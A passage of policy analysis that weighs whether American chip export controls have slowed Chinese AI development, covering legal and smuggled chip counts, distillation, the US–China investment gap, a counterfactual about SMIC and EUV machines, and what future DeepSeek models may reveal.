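The performance of Chinese models does not show whether the chip controls worked. Today's models still benefit from chips bought before the rules tightened. By ChinaTalk's count, legal purchases, including nearly 1.5 million H20s, come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled and rented chips add about 1.5 million more. If DePue is right, the success of the latest Chinese models shows that the rules let chips through, which is a different failure from Chinese developers no longer needing American chips.

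Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using. Distillation gives them some of the benefit of American computing without obtaining restricted chips, and it shortens their measured lag behind American models.

Nobody knows how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. According to a comment in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, American companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese ones. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing as China, based on Epoch AI's shares of 72 and 10 percent. If spending accounts for a factor of four or five, only a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 remains for the controls to explain. By the formula above, the controls would then put Chinese models one to three months further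 behind.

This probably understates the effect, because Chinese companies might have invested more if they could have bought better chips. AI Frontiers describes an alternative history in which the Dutch government allowed SMIC to buy its first extreme ultraviolet machine, which would have arrived in 2019. With state support, SMIC could then have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. China would have had its own supply of good accelerators and, with better tools for CXMT, probably its own HBM. But Huawei would have had fewer customers, and Chinese developers would have had less reason to economize on computing.

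Models trained in 2027 should provide better evidence. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then, and data centers that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies will need American licenses to continue after February. If DeepSeek really does train V5 on Ascend chips with Chinese memory, and V5 comes within a few months of the best American models, the shortage of American hardware will have mattered less than supporters of the controls expect. Outsiders would still have to find out which chips DeepSeek used and how much V5 had learned from American models.
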